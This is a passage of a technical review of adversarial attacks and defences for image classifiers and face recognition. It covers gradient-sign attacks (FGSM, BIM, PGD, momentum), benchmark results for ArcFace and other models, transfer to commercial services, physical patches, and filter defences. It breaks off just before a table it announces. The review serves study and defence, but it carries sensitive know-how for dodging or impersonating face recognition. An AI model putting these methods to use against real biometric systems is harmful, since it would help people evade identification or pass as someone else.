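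In their comparison on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM's single step halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest budget they tried, 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Raising the budget as far as 32 made hardly any further difference, although the linear formula predicts that a budget 16 times as large will raise the loss 16 times as much. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, by which point people couldn't recognise the pictures either. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48.

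Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes the same steps from a random starting point:

$$x_0=x+u,\qquad u_i\ \text{uniform between}\ -\varepsilon\ \text{and}\ +\varepsilon$$

After each step, the attacker projects the image back to the nearest point within the budget. Under a per-pixel limit, that point is the clipped image, so projection is identical to the clipping in BIM, although *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) treats it as a second difference between the two methods. PGD differs from BIM in its starting point, which lets the attacker run it several times from different places and keep the most damaging result.

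Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images of handwritten digits and small objects. The runs ended at many separate peaks of the loss within the budget. These peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better peaks than PGD, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist. Some of the perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which the linear approximation predicts a fall in the loss.

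### Momentum and transfer

A black-box attack has to transfer from one network to another, and following the first network's gradient closely can hinder this. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe FGSM as underfitting the network it attacks and BIM as overfitting it. FGSM computes the gradient once and uses it for the entire perturbation. BIM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it adapts to local features of one network's loss that other networks may not share.

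Their remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients and to follow its sign instead of the latest gradient's:

$$G_{t+1}=\mu\,G_t+\frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(x_t)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})$$

The total *G* starts at zero, and *μ* controls how much of it carries over from one step to the next. With *μ* = 0, the method reduces to BIM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With *T* steps of size *ε*/*T*, the change to each pixel can't exceed the budget *ε*.

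For example, a colour value might have normalised slopes of +3, −1 and +3, in some small unit, over three steps. BIM moves it up, down and up again, for a net gain of one step. With *μ* = 1 the running totals are 3, 2 and 5, so the momentum method moves it up all three times, even though the second slope is negative.

Dong and colleagues compared the three attacks on ImageNet photographs. They computed each attack on Inception v3 and then tested the same altered images on other classifiers. The figures are attack success rates.

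| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

BIM fooled the network the attacker had access to much more often than FGSM did, but it fooled every other network less often. A ranking of attacks from a white-box test may therefore not hold in a black-box one. The momentum method did as well as BIM in the white-box test and far better than both BIM and FGSM in the black-box one, though most of its images still failed to fool the unseen networks. Dong and colleagues also attacked several networks at once by averaging their outputs before the final softmax step, since a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

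### A loss without class labels

All of these attacks work by increasing a loss, and a classifier's loss depends on a class label. A deployed face network has no class labels, because the designer removed its classification layer after training. The attacker therefore has to attack the comparison between two embeddings.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, use the squared distance between the embeddings of two pictures:

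$$D(x,x^r)=\lVert f(x)-f(x^r)\rVert_2^2$$

Here *f* is the face network with its output scaled to length one, *x* is the picture that the attacker alters, and *x<sup>r</sup>* is a reference picture that he leaves alone. The system declares a match if *D* is below a threshold. For dodging, the reference shows the attacker himself, and he raises the distance. For impersonation, it shows the victim, and he lowers it. The FGSM step becomes

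$$x^{adv}=x\pm\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x,x^r)\big)$$

with a plus sign for dodging and a minus sign for impersonation. BIM, PGD and the momentum method change in the same way. The attacker swaps *L* for *D* and leaves the rest of the procedure alone.

Whether he uses distance or cosine similarity makes no difference to the step. For vectors of length one, expanding the square gives

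$$D=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+\lVert f(x^r)\rVert^2-2f(x)\cdot f(x^r)=2-2\cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between the embeddings. The slopes of the distance are minus two times the slopes of the cosine. Taking signs discards the factor of two, so raising one and lowering the other lead to exactly the same altered picture.

A dodging attacker who has only one photograph might try to push its embedding away from where it started, using the original photograph as the reference. FGSM then fails completely. The gradient of the distance is

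$$\nabla_x D=2\,J^{\top}\big(f(x)-f(x^r)\big)$$

where *J* is the table of slopes of every embedding number with respect to every colour value. If the two pictures are identical, the bracket is zero, and so is the whole gradient. The distance is at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat in every direction. Every sign is then zero, and the attack returns the photograph unchanged. In practice, rounding errors can leave minute slopes, which the sign function inflates to the full *ε*, and the attacker gets little better than noise.

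A second photograph of the same person solves the problem, because its embedding differs from the first and the bracket is no longer zero. Yang and colleagues use such pairs for dodging. A random start also works, because adding a little noise moves the embedding slightly away from the minimum, and the gradient then points uphill. A single step of size *ε* from a random start, followed by clipping, leaves about half the colour values short of the limit, so a random start suits an iterative attack better.

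*AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) adapts FGSM with a loss that compares a picture with its own attacked copy. Taken literally, this loss has zero gradient at the first step, when the two are still identical. The paper nevertheless shows a face whose similarity to its original fell to 0.27 after FGSM and to 0.12 after PGD, so the software presumably started from a slightly altered picture. Even with a random start, the loss only approximates the system's own comparison, because the stored template normally comes from another photograph. A change that moves the embedding away from one photograph's may not move it away from the other's as quickly. Using a second photograph as the reference brings the loss closer to the comparison the attacker has to defeat.

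### How far a face has to move

For one public ArcFace model, Yang and colleagues give a distance threshold of 1.432, chosen on the LFW test set. Since *D* = 2 − 2 cos *θ*, this corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 1.432/2 = 0.284. If two photographs of the same person have a cosine of 0.70, their distance is 0.60, and an attacker has to raise it by about 0.83 to dodge recognition.

The linear formula gives an estimate of whether he can. Take a mean absolute slope of 0.001 per colour value, on the 0 to 1 scale. This figure is invented for the example and does not come from a measurement. With 37,632 colour values and a budget of 8/255, the estimated rise is

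$$37{,}632\times0.001\times\frac{8}{255}\approx1.18$$

This is more than the 0.83 he needs. The distance would rise to 1.78, a cosine of 0.11, and the system would reject him. By the same formula, a budget of about 5.6/255 would be just enough. The invented slope is probably too small for this model, since Yang and colleagues found that FGSM could dodge the model with a median budget of 1.97/255.

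The estimate can't hold for large budgets. The distance between two vectors of length one never exceeds 4, but at a budget of 24/255 the formula predicts 4.14. The slopes change long before that, as the image moves into regions where the network responds differently. Their average size may rise or fall, so the formula may overestimate or underestimate the distance. Some colour values also start at or near black or white and can't move by the full *ε*. The formula is most useful for showing how large an effect tiny slopes can have together. To find the distance in an actual attack, the attacker should run the altered picture through the network and measure it.

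The result also depends on the threshold. Deb and colleagues give a stricter ArcFace threshold, a cosine of 0.36, which accepts 0.1% of impostor comparisons. It may be for a different ArcFace model than the earlier one, so the table uses both thresholds only as examples. The genuine pair again has a cosine of 0.70, and the impersonator starts at a cosine of 0.05 with his victim, a distance of 1.90. The budgets come from the linear formula with the same invented slope.

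| Threshold | Rise needed for dodging | Budget for dodging | Fall needed for impersonation | Budget for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine 0.284 (distance 1.432) | 0.83 | 5.6/255 | 0.47 | 3.2/255 |
| Cosine 0.36 (distance 1.28) | 0.68 | 4.6/255 | 0.62 | 4.2/255 |

A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, just as it reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. A bank that fears impersonation can gain some protection by raising its threshold, but doing the same in a watchlist search would make it easier for people on the list to avoid detection.

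Impersonation, generally the harder attack, takes the smaller budget in both rows because both thresholds are closer to the impostor's starting point than to the genuine user's. Yang and colleagues' measurements on the first model agree, with a median FGSM budget of 1.42/255 for impersonation. Which of the two goals is harder therefore depends on the threshold.

### The limits of a one-step test

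FGSM tests only one of the changes the budget allows. If that change is harmful, the picture is vulnerable within that budget, but a picture that survives it may still be vulnerable to another allowed change. The share of pictures that survive FGSM is therefore an upper bound on the share that would survive the best possible attack, and that second share may be much lower.

Measuring a system's worst-case robustness would require finding the worst allowed change for every picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this is usually intractable, so testers have to rely on particular attacks. A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate average accuracy, but they will not reveal the worst case. A system that fails once in a billion random trials will probably show no failures in a million, yet an attacker may know how to cause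 the failure every time.

Mądry and colleagues measured the gap on a network they had trained to resist attacks, using small colour photographs and a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points. The 45.8% figure is also an upper bound, though a more believable one. The gap also appears in attacks on ArcFace, where the median budget needed for dodging was 1.97/255 with FGSM and 1.53/255 with 20 steps of BIM.

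Some one-step results cannot reflect the worst case. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence whose designers reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on the 0 to 1 scale, having tested it only with FGSM. Any budget of 0.5 or more lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the right answers from that. FGSM missed this change, although finding it requires no gradient.

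Defences can also make FGSM fail through gradient masking. If a system's output is flat or jagged around each picture, the attacker can't use the gradients to find harmful changes, even though those changes still exist. A similar failure occurs without any defence when a picture is compared with itself. The gradient is exactly zero, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged, but the attack can start if the picture is compared with a second photograph or a little noise is added. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that testers design attacks for the specific defence and also try attacks that need no gradients.

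Their recommendations for catching faulty tests include checking that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones. With the same budget, an iterative attack has more chances to find a harmful change, so if it does worse, there is probably a fault in the attack or in the gradients it relies on. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) identified such a case in the published tests of a defence called Sabre, where the network had appeared more accurate after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

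Carlini and colleagues also supplied a checklist for testers. According to a later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), it includes an instruction not to use FGSM at all. That seems too strict when FGSM is one of several attacks, because it takes very little compute and can transfer better than BIM. FGSM remains common as a main test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses it as the primary gradient-based check on medical models, but warns that resistance to FGSM is only partial evidence of robustness.

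## Attacks on ArcFace and other face models, 2018 to 2026

*Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018), one of the earliest systematic tests of deep face networks, relied mostly on distortions that need no gradients. The researchers drew thin black lines across face pictures, flipped the most significant bits of randomly chosen pixels, and covered the eyes, forehead or beard area. They compared four deep networks with a commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. The table gives the share of genuine pairs each system accepted at an FMR of 1% on PaSC, a collection of 4,688 frontal photographs of 293 people, after the researchers distorted a random half of the pictures.

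| System | Clean | Grid lines | Flipped bits | Eyes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 0% |
| OpenFace | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| VGG-Face | 54.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| LightCNN | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 24.4% |
| L-CSSE | 61.2% | 43.1% | 36.9% | 39.1% |

Grids and noise hurt VGG-Face and OpenFace more than they hurt the older commercial matcher, which Goswami and colleagues concluded was true of deep networks generally. But L-CSSE, also a deep network, lost about 30% of its accepted pairs to grid lines, while the commercial matcher lost 40%.

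The distorted pictures alone cannot explain why the VGG-Face figures are so low. Half the pictures were clean, so about a quarter of the genuine pairs had no distortion, and at an unchanged threshold those pairs would have kept the acceptance rate near 14%. The threshold for an FMR of 1% must therefore have risen, presumably because pictures of different people scored as more alike when they had similar grids over them. An operator with a fixed threshold would have seen fewer rejections and more false matches.

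The study also included two gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and universal perturbations, but only on VGG-Face. Both reduced its accuracy about as much as the simple distortions did. Neither is a gradient-sign attack, and the study did not include ArcFace, which was then new.

### Fifteen models under the same attacks

Yang and colleagues filled both gaps with RobFR. They collected 15 models without any defence. Four were public downloads (FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace), and the researchers trained the other eleven on MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of celebrity photographs. All 15 scored between 98.2% and 99.7% on LFW. The dodging attacks used 3,000 pairs of the same person, and the impersonation attacks used 3,000 pairs of different people. The researchers repeated the tests on video frames from YouTube Faces and on frontal and profile views from CFP-FP. In 2021 they added a fourth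 dataset, MegaFace, and two commercial services.

For each pair, the researchers searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded, and they reported the median over all pairs. An attack with the median budget therefore fools the model on about half of the pairs. The paper shows full success rates only as curves. The table lists median budgets for white-box attacks on LFW, on the 0 to 255 scale, with dodging first and impersonation second. BIM and the momentum method took 20 steps.

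| Model | FGSM | BIM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (public) | 1.97 / 1.42 | 1.53 / 1.20 | 1.62 / 1.25 |
| CosFace (public) | 1.69 / 1.25 | 1.30 / 1.00 | 1.39 / 1.06 |
| FaceNet (public) | 1.75 / 2.14 | 1.17 / 1.31 | 1.28 / 1.42 |
| ResNet-50, softmax | 2.64 / 1.44 | 1.59 / 1.05 | 1.75 / 1.11 |
| ShuffleNet V1, softmax | 2.02 / 0.97 | 1.28 / 0.77 | 1.39 / 0.80 |

Ordinary digital images store colour values in whole steps. Changing each value by at most two steps, which no one would see, gives an attacker a larger budget than every BIM and momentum median in the benchmark, for all 15 models and both goals.

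BIM needed a smaller budget than FGSM on every model, but the margin varied widely. For dodging, FGSM needed 29% more than BIM on ArcFace and 66% more on ResNet-50. A one-step test can therefore rank models wrongly. FGSM needed a slightly larger budget to dodge ShuffleNet V1 than the public ArcFace (2.02 against 1.97), but BIM needed a smaller one (1.28 against 1.53). Momentum made the attack slightly less effective in the white-box test, as one would expect of a method designed to transfer between models.

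Yang and colleagues also measured the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel. To dodge ArcFace, BIM with twenty gradient steps needed a typical (root-mean-square) change of 0.83 brightness steps, and FGSM needed 1.09. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses much more computation to search directly for the smallest successful change, needed 0.79, about 5% less than BIM.

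### Loss and architecture

Yang and colleagues trained most of the models themselves, so they could vary the loss and the network independently. The next table gives the BIM medians for those eleven models. IResNet-50 is a variant of ResNet-50 that is common in face recognition.

| Network | Loss | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet-50 | Softmax | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| IResNet-50 | SphereFace | 1.50 | 1.25 |
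| IResNet-50 | AM-softmax | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| IResNet-50 | CosFace | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| IResNet-50 | ArcFace | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| MobileFaceNet | Softmax | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNet V1 | Softmax | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | Softmax | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| MobileNet | Softmax | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| MobileNet V2 | Softmax | 1.17 | 0.91 |

On the same network, ArcFace's margin increased the pixel change needed for dodging by 0.06 of a brightness step and reduced the change needed for impersonation by 0.16. None of the margin losses resisted impersonation better than plain softmax. These results are consistent with the ArcFace loss, which does not penalise sensitivity to pixel changes.

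Yang and colleagues note that AM-softmax and CosFace have the same formula, yet the gap between them for dodging (1.41 against 1.78) is the largest between any two losses in the table. This gap must come from the settings, the training run or the threshold, which they chose separately for each model to maximise its accuracy. Any of these could also account for the smaller gaps between the other losses.

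Architecture mattered more. Among networks trained with softmax, the medians ranged from 1.17 to 1.66 for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation, and the lightweight networks designed for phones were the weakest. Yang and colleagues advise designers to choose a larger network. The result helps explain what makes a model fragile, but a larger network is a very weak defence, because the best of these networks improves on the worst by only about half a brightness step.

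### Attacks computed on another network

Instead of relying on transfer, an attacker can send the target many trial pictures and learn from its responses, but this is slow. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) reports that one earlier attack of this kind needed at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic face, and that most commercial matchers permit only a few queries at a time. Transfer requires no queries while the attacker prepares the picture.

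In their transfer tests, Yang and colleagues computed attacks on each of 15 models and tried them on the other 14. They allowed perturbations of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, about five times the median BIM needed to dodge ArcFace with access to its weights. Attacks transferred best between networks with similar architectures, and the IResNet-50 models were the best sources overall. The lightweight networks were easy targets whatever the source. Models trained with AM-softmax, CosFace and ArcFace also shared many weaknesses. FaceNet, which has a different architecture and an older loss based on distances instead of angles, was the poorest source. Yang and colleagues suggest that an unusual design might limit transfer, although that would only help while attackers had no similar network to compute attacks on.

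They also found that face networks rely on different parts of the same face. A perturbation that depends on the regions important to one network may miss those important to another. Their attack, landmark-guided cutout, hides small areas around the eyes, nose and other landmarks while it computes the perturbation, which spreads the changes more widely. It transferred better than FGSM, BIM or the momentum method.

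The same attack worked on face recognition services whose design and training data Yang and colleagues did not know. Pictures computed on the four public models succeeded in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts against Microsoft's service. Tencent's service was more resistant, but Yang and colleagues still did not consider it reliable. They set the thresholds for both services to maximise accuracy on LFW, so both success rates would differ for a customer with a stricter threshold.

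Yang and colleagues report that dodging is generally easier than impersonation, as it was against Microsoft's service. In their white-box results, however, impersonation needed a smaller budget than dodging on 14 of the 15 models, all except FaceNet. The results probably differ because a gradient computed on another network only approximates the target's, which is often enough for dodging, while impersonation needs a more exact direction.

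### AdvFaces, a learned attack

An attacker can also train a network to produce the perturbations. In *AdvFaces*, a generator takes a photograph and outputs a faint mask to add to it. During training, a second network penalises results that do not look like real photographs, while the generator learns to lower or raise a similarity score computed by FaceNet. Once trained, the generator takes about 0.01 seconds per picture and needs no access to any face network. It alters mainly the eyebrows, eyes and nose, whereas FGSM and PGD alter the whole picture.

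Deb and colleagues computed every attack on FaceNet and tested the results on other matchers, at thresholds that accept 0.1% of ordinary impostors. The table gives success rates on LFW, first for dodging and then for impersonation.

| Target | FGSM | PGD | AdvFaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (white-box) | 99.96% / 13.04% | 99.70% / 76.79% | 99.67% / 20.85% |
| SphereFace | 98.71% / 2.34% | 99.34% / 9.03% | 97.22% / 20.19% |
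| ArcFace | 35.30% / 8.34% | 33.25% / 19.50% | 64.53% / 24.30% |
| Commercial matcher A | 32.48% / 1.40% | 18.74% / 1.76% | 82.98% / 20.75% |
| Commercial matcher B | 18.75% / 4.67% | 1.49% / 12.49% | 60.71% / 19.85% |

AdvFaces made ArcFace reject 64.53% of the attacked genuine pairs. For impersonation, it was much less successful than PGD against FaceNet, the model it was trained on, but its success rate did not drop on other matchers. About a fifth to a quarter of impersonation attempts succeeded against each of the five matchers tested, though these rates come from only ten randomly chosen victims.

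The comparison probably overstates AdvFaces' advantage. For dodging, the PGD code moved the embedding toward that of a randomly chosen stranger, rather than just away from the genuine template. This is harder than dodging requires and may be why PGD did worse than FGSM on ArcFace and both commercial matchers. Attacks made on FaceNet also transferred worst in RobFR, so FGSM or PGD on a network closer to ArcFace would probably have done better than 33% to 35%.

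Judging by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures, the gradient-sign attacks changed pictures more visibly than AdvFaces did. For dodging, the similarity was 0.95 for AdvFaces, 0.25 for FGSM and 0.29 for PGD. Deb and colleagues had raised the FGSM budget from 0.01 to 0.08 to make the attack stronger. If the budget refers to the −1 to 1 scale on which they feed pictures to the networks, 0.08 is about 10 of 255 brightness steps. For impersonation, FGSM's similarity was 0.48. The large difference between FGSM's two scores is hard to explain, since it changes nearly every pixel by the full budget in both cases, so the similarity figures deserve some caution.

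Other studies report very different dodging rates for ArcFace. *FaceGuard* (2020), which presents a defence, reports that an undefended ArcFace model accepted 34.27% of genuine pairs under attack at an FMR of 0.1%, close to the rate under AdvFaces. In *Benign Adversarial Attack* (2021), which treats dodging as a way to protect people from unwanted recognition, adversarial changes defeated an ArcFace model on 98.5% of images in LFW and 95.8% in AgeDB-30, a dataset with large age differences. Make-up alone defeated it on only 5.1% and 9.5%, respectively. Attack success rates on ArcFace therefore mean little without the source network, budget and threshold.

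### Through the camera

All the gradient-sign results so far come from digital files. Yang and colleagues aligned and cropped each face before attacking it, so neither the camera nor the face detector could disturb the pattern. Only an injection attack gives an attacker the same advantage. Deb and colleagues describe a less obvious route, in which an attacked picture is enrolled in the database. The person can then show the camera his ordinary face and fail to match his own record.

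When a camera captures a faint pattern, blur alone can remove much of it. If the signs of the changes vary at random from pixel to pixel, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts the typical change to a third, so a change of 8 intensity levels shrinks to less than 3. This is only a rough guide, because real perturbations are not random and smoother ones survive blur better.

Physical attacks usually make large changes to a small area that can pass as clothing or an accessory, instead of small changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists adversarial patches for the face and patterned eyeglass frames that help the wearer evade recognition or pass as someone else. *AdvHat* (2019) put the pattern on a hat and attacked a public ResNet-100 trained with ArcFace, the same kind of network that Wang and colleagues later used for face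 recognition in their multimodal login system. The limits on perturbation size in RobFR don't apply to these attacks. Yang and colleagues left patches out of RobFR because their effect depends so much on position, shape and size that they would be difficult to compare fairly across thousands of varied photographs.

A complete system may also use an anti-spoofing model to check whether the face in front of the camera is live. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) reports that these models stop many attacks that work on a recognition network alone. It also presents an attack that targets both the recognition and anti-spoofing models, so the check makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Success rates for a recognition network alone, including every rate in the tables above, therefore probably overstate the risk to a system that has this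 check.

### The 2025 challenge

The most recent large comparison was a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics in September 2025. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues describe its two tracks in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (2025). Teams had to tell attacked pictures from clean ones in the detection track, and build a recognition system that kept working under attack in the resilience track. Biometric Update's *IJCB's facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off* reported prizes of up to $3,500 for open-source solutions. Ten groups asked for the data, and the organisers published the results of the five best teams.

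The organisers computed the attacks on a public ArcFace model and did not use it again, so the competition measured how well the attacks transferred to other models. Teams received pictures from LFW and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and versions altered by ten attacks, including BIM and the momentum method. The rules limited training to this material, though the winning resilience entry started from a network pretrained on another dataset, CASIA-WebFace.

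The final test used four attacks on a private collection of good-quality photos like those in visa applications, with 44,000 dodging and 220,000 impersonation attempts. SI-FGSM averages gradients over several scaled copies of the photo to improve transfer to other models, and PI-FGSM works on local patches. The other two, grid lines and flipped bits, are the distortions Goswami and colleagues used in 2018. PI-FGSM was also among the ten attacks in the training material, although Tremoço and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen.

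The table gives attack success rates for the resilience track. Gradient Ascent submitted two similar systems, and the figures are for the better one.

| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (EER) | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Grid lines, dodging | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Flipped bits, dodging | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
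| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |

Simple image distortions were more effective than the gradient attacks, whereas the two had been about equally effective in the 2018 tests on VGG-Face. Grid lines and flipped bits defeated every system more than half the time, and producing them doesn't require a neural network. However, they only help an attacker avoid being recognized, and they leave marks that a guard would notice.

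Team-Roma won by blurring each picture before passing it to a FaceNet model. SI-FGSM impersonation then succeeded in only 6.10% of attempts. If the organisers used the EER threshold, the model would have accepted about 4% of ordinary impostors without any attack, so the attack added very little. The blur may not fully explain this result, because FaceNet differs considerably from the ArcFace model the organisers used to compute the attacks, and the results do not include FaceNet without the blur. Against PI-FGSM, the Gradient Ascent team did better than Team-Roma with a denoising network followed by IR-SE50, the architecture of the public ArcFace model in RobFR.

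The high clean error rates limit how far these results apply to a good face recognition system. Even the winner's EER of 4.11% is poor for visa-quality photographs, and SaeidUCC's system was close to guessing even without an attack. The organisers ranked systems by a robustness score, which multiplies the share of attacks that fail by one minus the EER. SaeidUCC's system scored highest against grid lines, despite an EER of 42.82% under that attack.

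Tremoço and colleagues claim for all teams that dodging does more damage than impersonation, but SaeidUCC's system did slightly worse against impersonation than against dodging under both gradient attacks. The claim holds for the other systems, as it did for transferred attacks in RobFR.

Detection went better. BioLab's winning entry missed 0.19% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. BioLab trained a separate small network to recognise each of the ten known attacks, then added up the networks' scores. Team-Roma's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean pictures but missed 8.73% of attacks, mostly because it was poor at detecting grid lines. SaeidUCC's detector labelled every picture clean. The best detectors caught the gradient attacks almost perfectly, but the organisers had computed those attacks without trying to evade detection, so the result does not cover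 an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Newer measurements

*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) reports recent figures for ArcFace and AdaFace. It studies systems that alter a face to hide the person's identity, so its results do not apply directly to face login. The attacks use CosFace as the source network, and ArcFace and AdaFace then compare the resulting faces. The reported rates fall as the threshold gets stricter, so they count matches, not rejections.

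PGD with a per-pixel limit was the strongest of ten attacks on faces from the video dataset FaceForensics++. ArcFace declared a match in 36.54% of cases at a threshold that accepts one impostor in 1,000, in 23.72% at one in 10,000, and in 6.65% at one in 100,000. The next best attack reached 21.10% at the loosest threshold, and simulated snow and fog stayed below 2%. AdaFace matched more often than ArcFace, in 49.99% of cases at one in 1,000. A stricter threshold thus gave far more protection than AdaFace's newer loss, though it usually also rejects more genuine users.

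The study also ran each attack with two objectives, cosine distance and Euclidean distance. For PGD on ArcFace at the loosest threshold, the rates were 36.54% with cosine distance and 36.15% with Euclidean distance. The two objectives give the same gradient signs, so the small difference is about what random starting points would produce.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports success rates of 96.69% to 100% on LFW against two target models. These rates can't be compared with those for FGSM or PGD, because the attack generates faces, while FGSM and PGD change the pixels of a given photograph within a small limit.

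Several of the older results have no published update. The median budgets in RobFR are for models from 2020 or earlier, and no comparable table seems to exist for AdaFace or other current networks. The 2025 challenge used ArcFace only to compute attacks, not as a target. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of Microsoft's and Tencent's services, so the 76.7% and 65.0% figures apply to the 2021 versions. The AdvFaces results for two commercial matchers are older still, and Deb and colleagues did not name the products, so no one else can check whether later versions do better.

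## Defences tested on face recognition, 2018 to 2026

A defender can alter an image before it reaches the network, reject images that look tampered with, or train the network so that small changes to an image shift its embeddings less. Kilany and Mahfouz group the first two as preprocessing because both leave the network unchanged. They call the third, adversarial training, the most popular defence.

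A defence's test results depend heavily on what the attacker knows about it. In a non-adaptive test, the researcher computes the attack on the undefended network, then adds the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Most of the encouraging figures for filters and purifiers come from non-adaptive tests, which are much easier to pass.

### Filters

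A gradient-sign perturbation combines many tiny changes that matter only together, so an operation that disturbs fine detail may disrupt it. JPEG compression represents each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones roughly or not at all. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Random resizing scales the picture to a random size and pads it with a border of random width, so the attacker can't predict exactly where each pixel will land. A designer can add any of these filters without retraining the network.

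Yang and colleagues tested all three in RobFR. The table gives accuracy on clean LFW pairs and the median budget for white-box attacks, with dodging first and impersonation second. The budget is the largest change to any colour value, on the 0 to 255 scale, for FGSM and BIM, and the root-mean-square change for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Yang and colleagues do not say which network they used with the filters, so the first row gives the range across their 15 undefended models.

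| Filter | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2–99.7% | 1.31–2.64 / 0.97–2.14 | 1.06–1.78 / 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 / 0.39–0.71 |
| JPEG | 99.6% | 4.19 / 3.31 | 2.77 / 2.23 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 3.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.12 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
| Random resizing | 99.4% | 8.00 / 10.31 | 4.56 / 4.77 | 1.86 / 2.02 |

The filters barely reduced clean accuracy. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction made harmful changes harder to find but didn't remove them. FGSM needed a budget of 4.19 to dodge the JPEG model, compared with at most 2.64 for the undefended models. But the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches much harder, broke the JPEG model with changes no larger than it needed on undefended ones. The difference in units between the two attacks doesn't explain this, because BIM needed a root-mean-square change of 1.36 to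 dodge the same model, almost twice as much as the Carlini and Wagner attack.

Random resizing was a stronger defence, and even the strongest attack needed more than twice the budget required against the undefended model. The momentum method needed a slightly larger budget than BIM on every undefended model but a smaller one on the randomised model (4.25 against 4.56 for dodging). Momentum adds up gradients from successive steps, so on the randomised model it also averages over random resizings. An attack that averaged over many resizings at each step would probably do better still, but RobFR does not include one, so the result for random resizing needs some caution.

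### Cheap filters against FGSM and PGD

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) tested four filters on a complete verification system built from public parts. The system used InceptionResnetV1, a FaceNet-type network pretrained on VGGFace2, a large face collection. Its threshold was a cosine of 0.227, the equal error rate point on a separate set of people. The system classified 91.71% of clean test pairs correctly.

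For the attacks, Mahmoudifar took 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs that the system had judged correctly, and altered one aligned crop in each pair. The limits on the change to each colour value went up to 0.010 on a −1 to 1 scale, which is only about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels. PGD took seven steps, each a seventh of the limit, so a colour value that changed direction even once could not reach the limit. Larger steps might have done more damage.

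PGD at the largest budget made the system accept 82.5% of impostors and reject 49.5% of genuine users. The clean scores partly explain the difference. Impostor pairs had an average cosine similarity of −0.01 and had to rise by about 0.24 to reach the threshold, while genuine pairs averaged 0.61 and had to fall by 0.38.

The next table gives the share of all 400 pairs that the system judged correctly with each filter, with both attacks at the largest budget.

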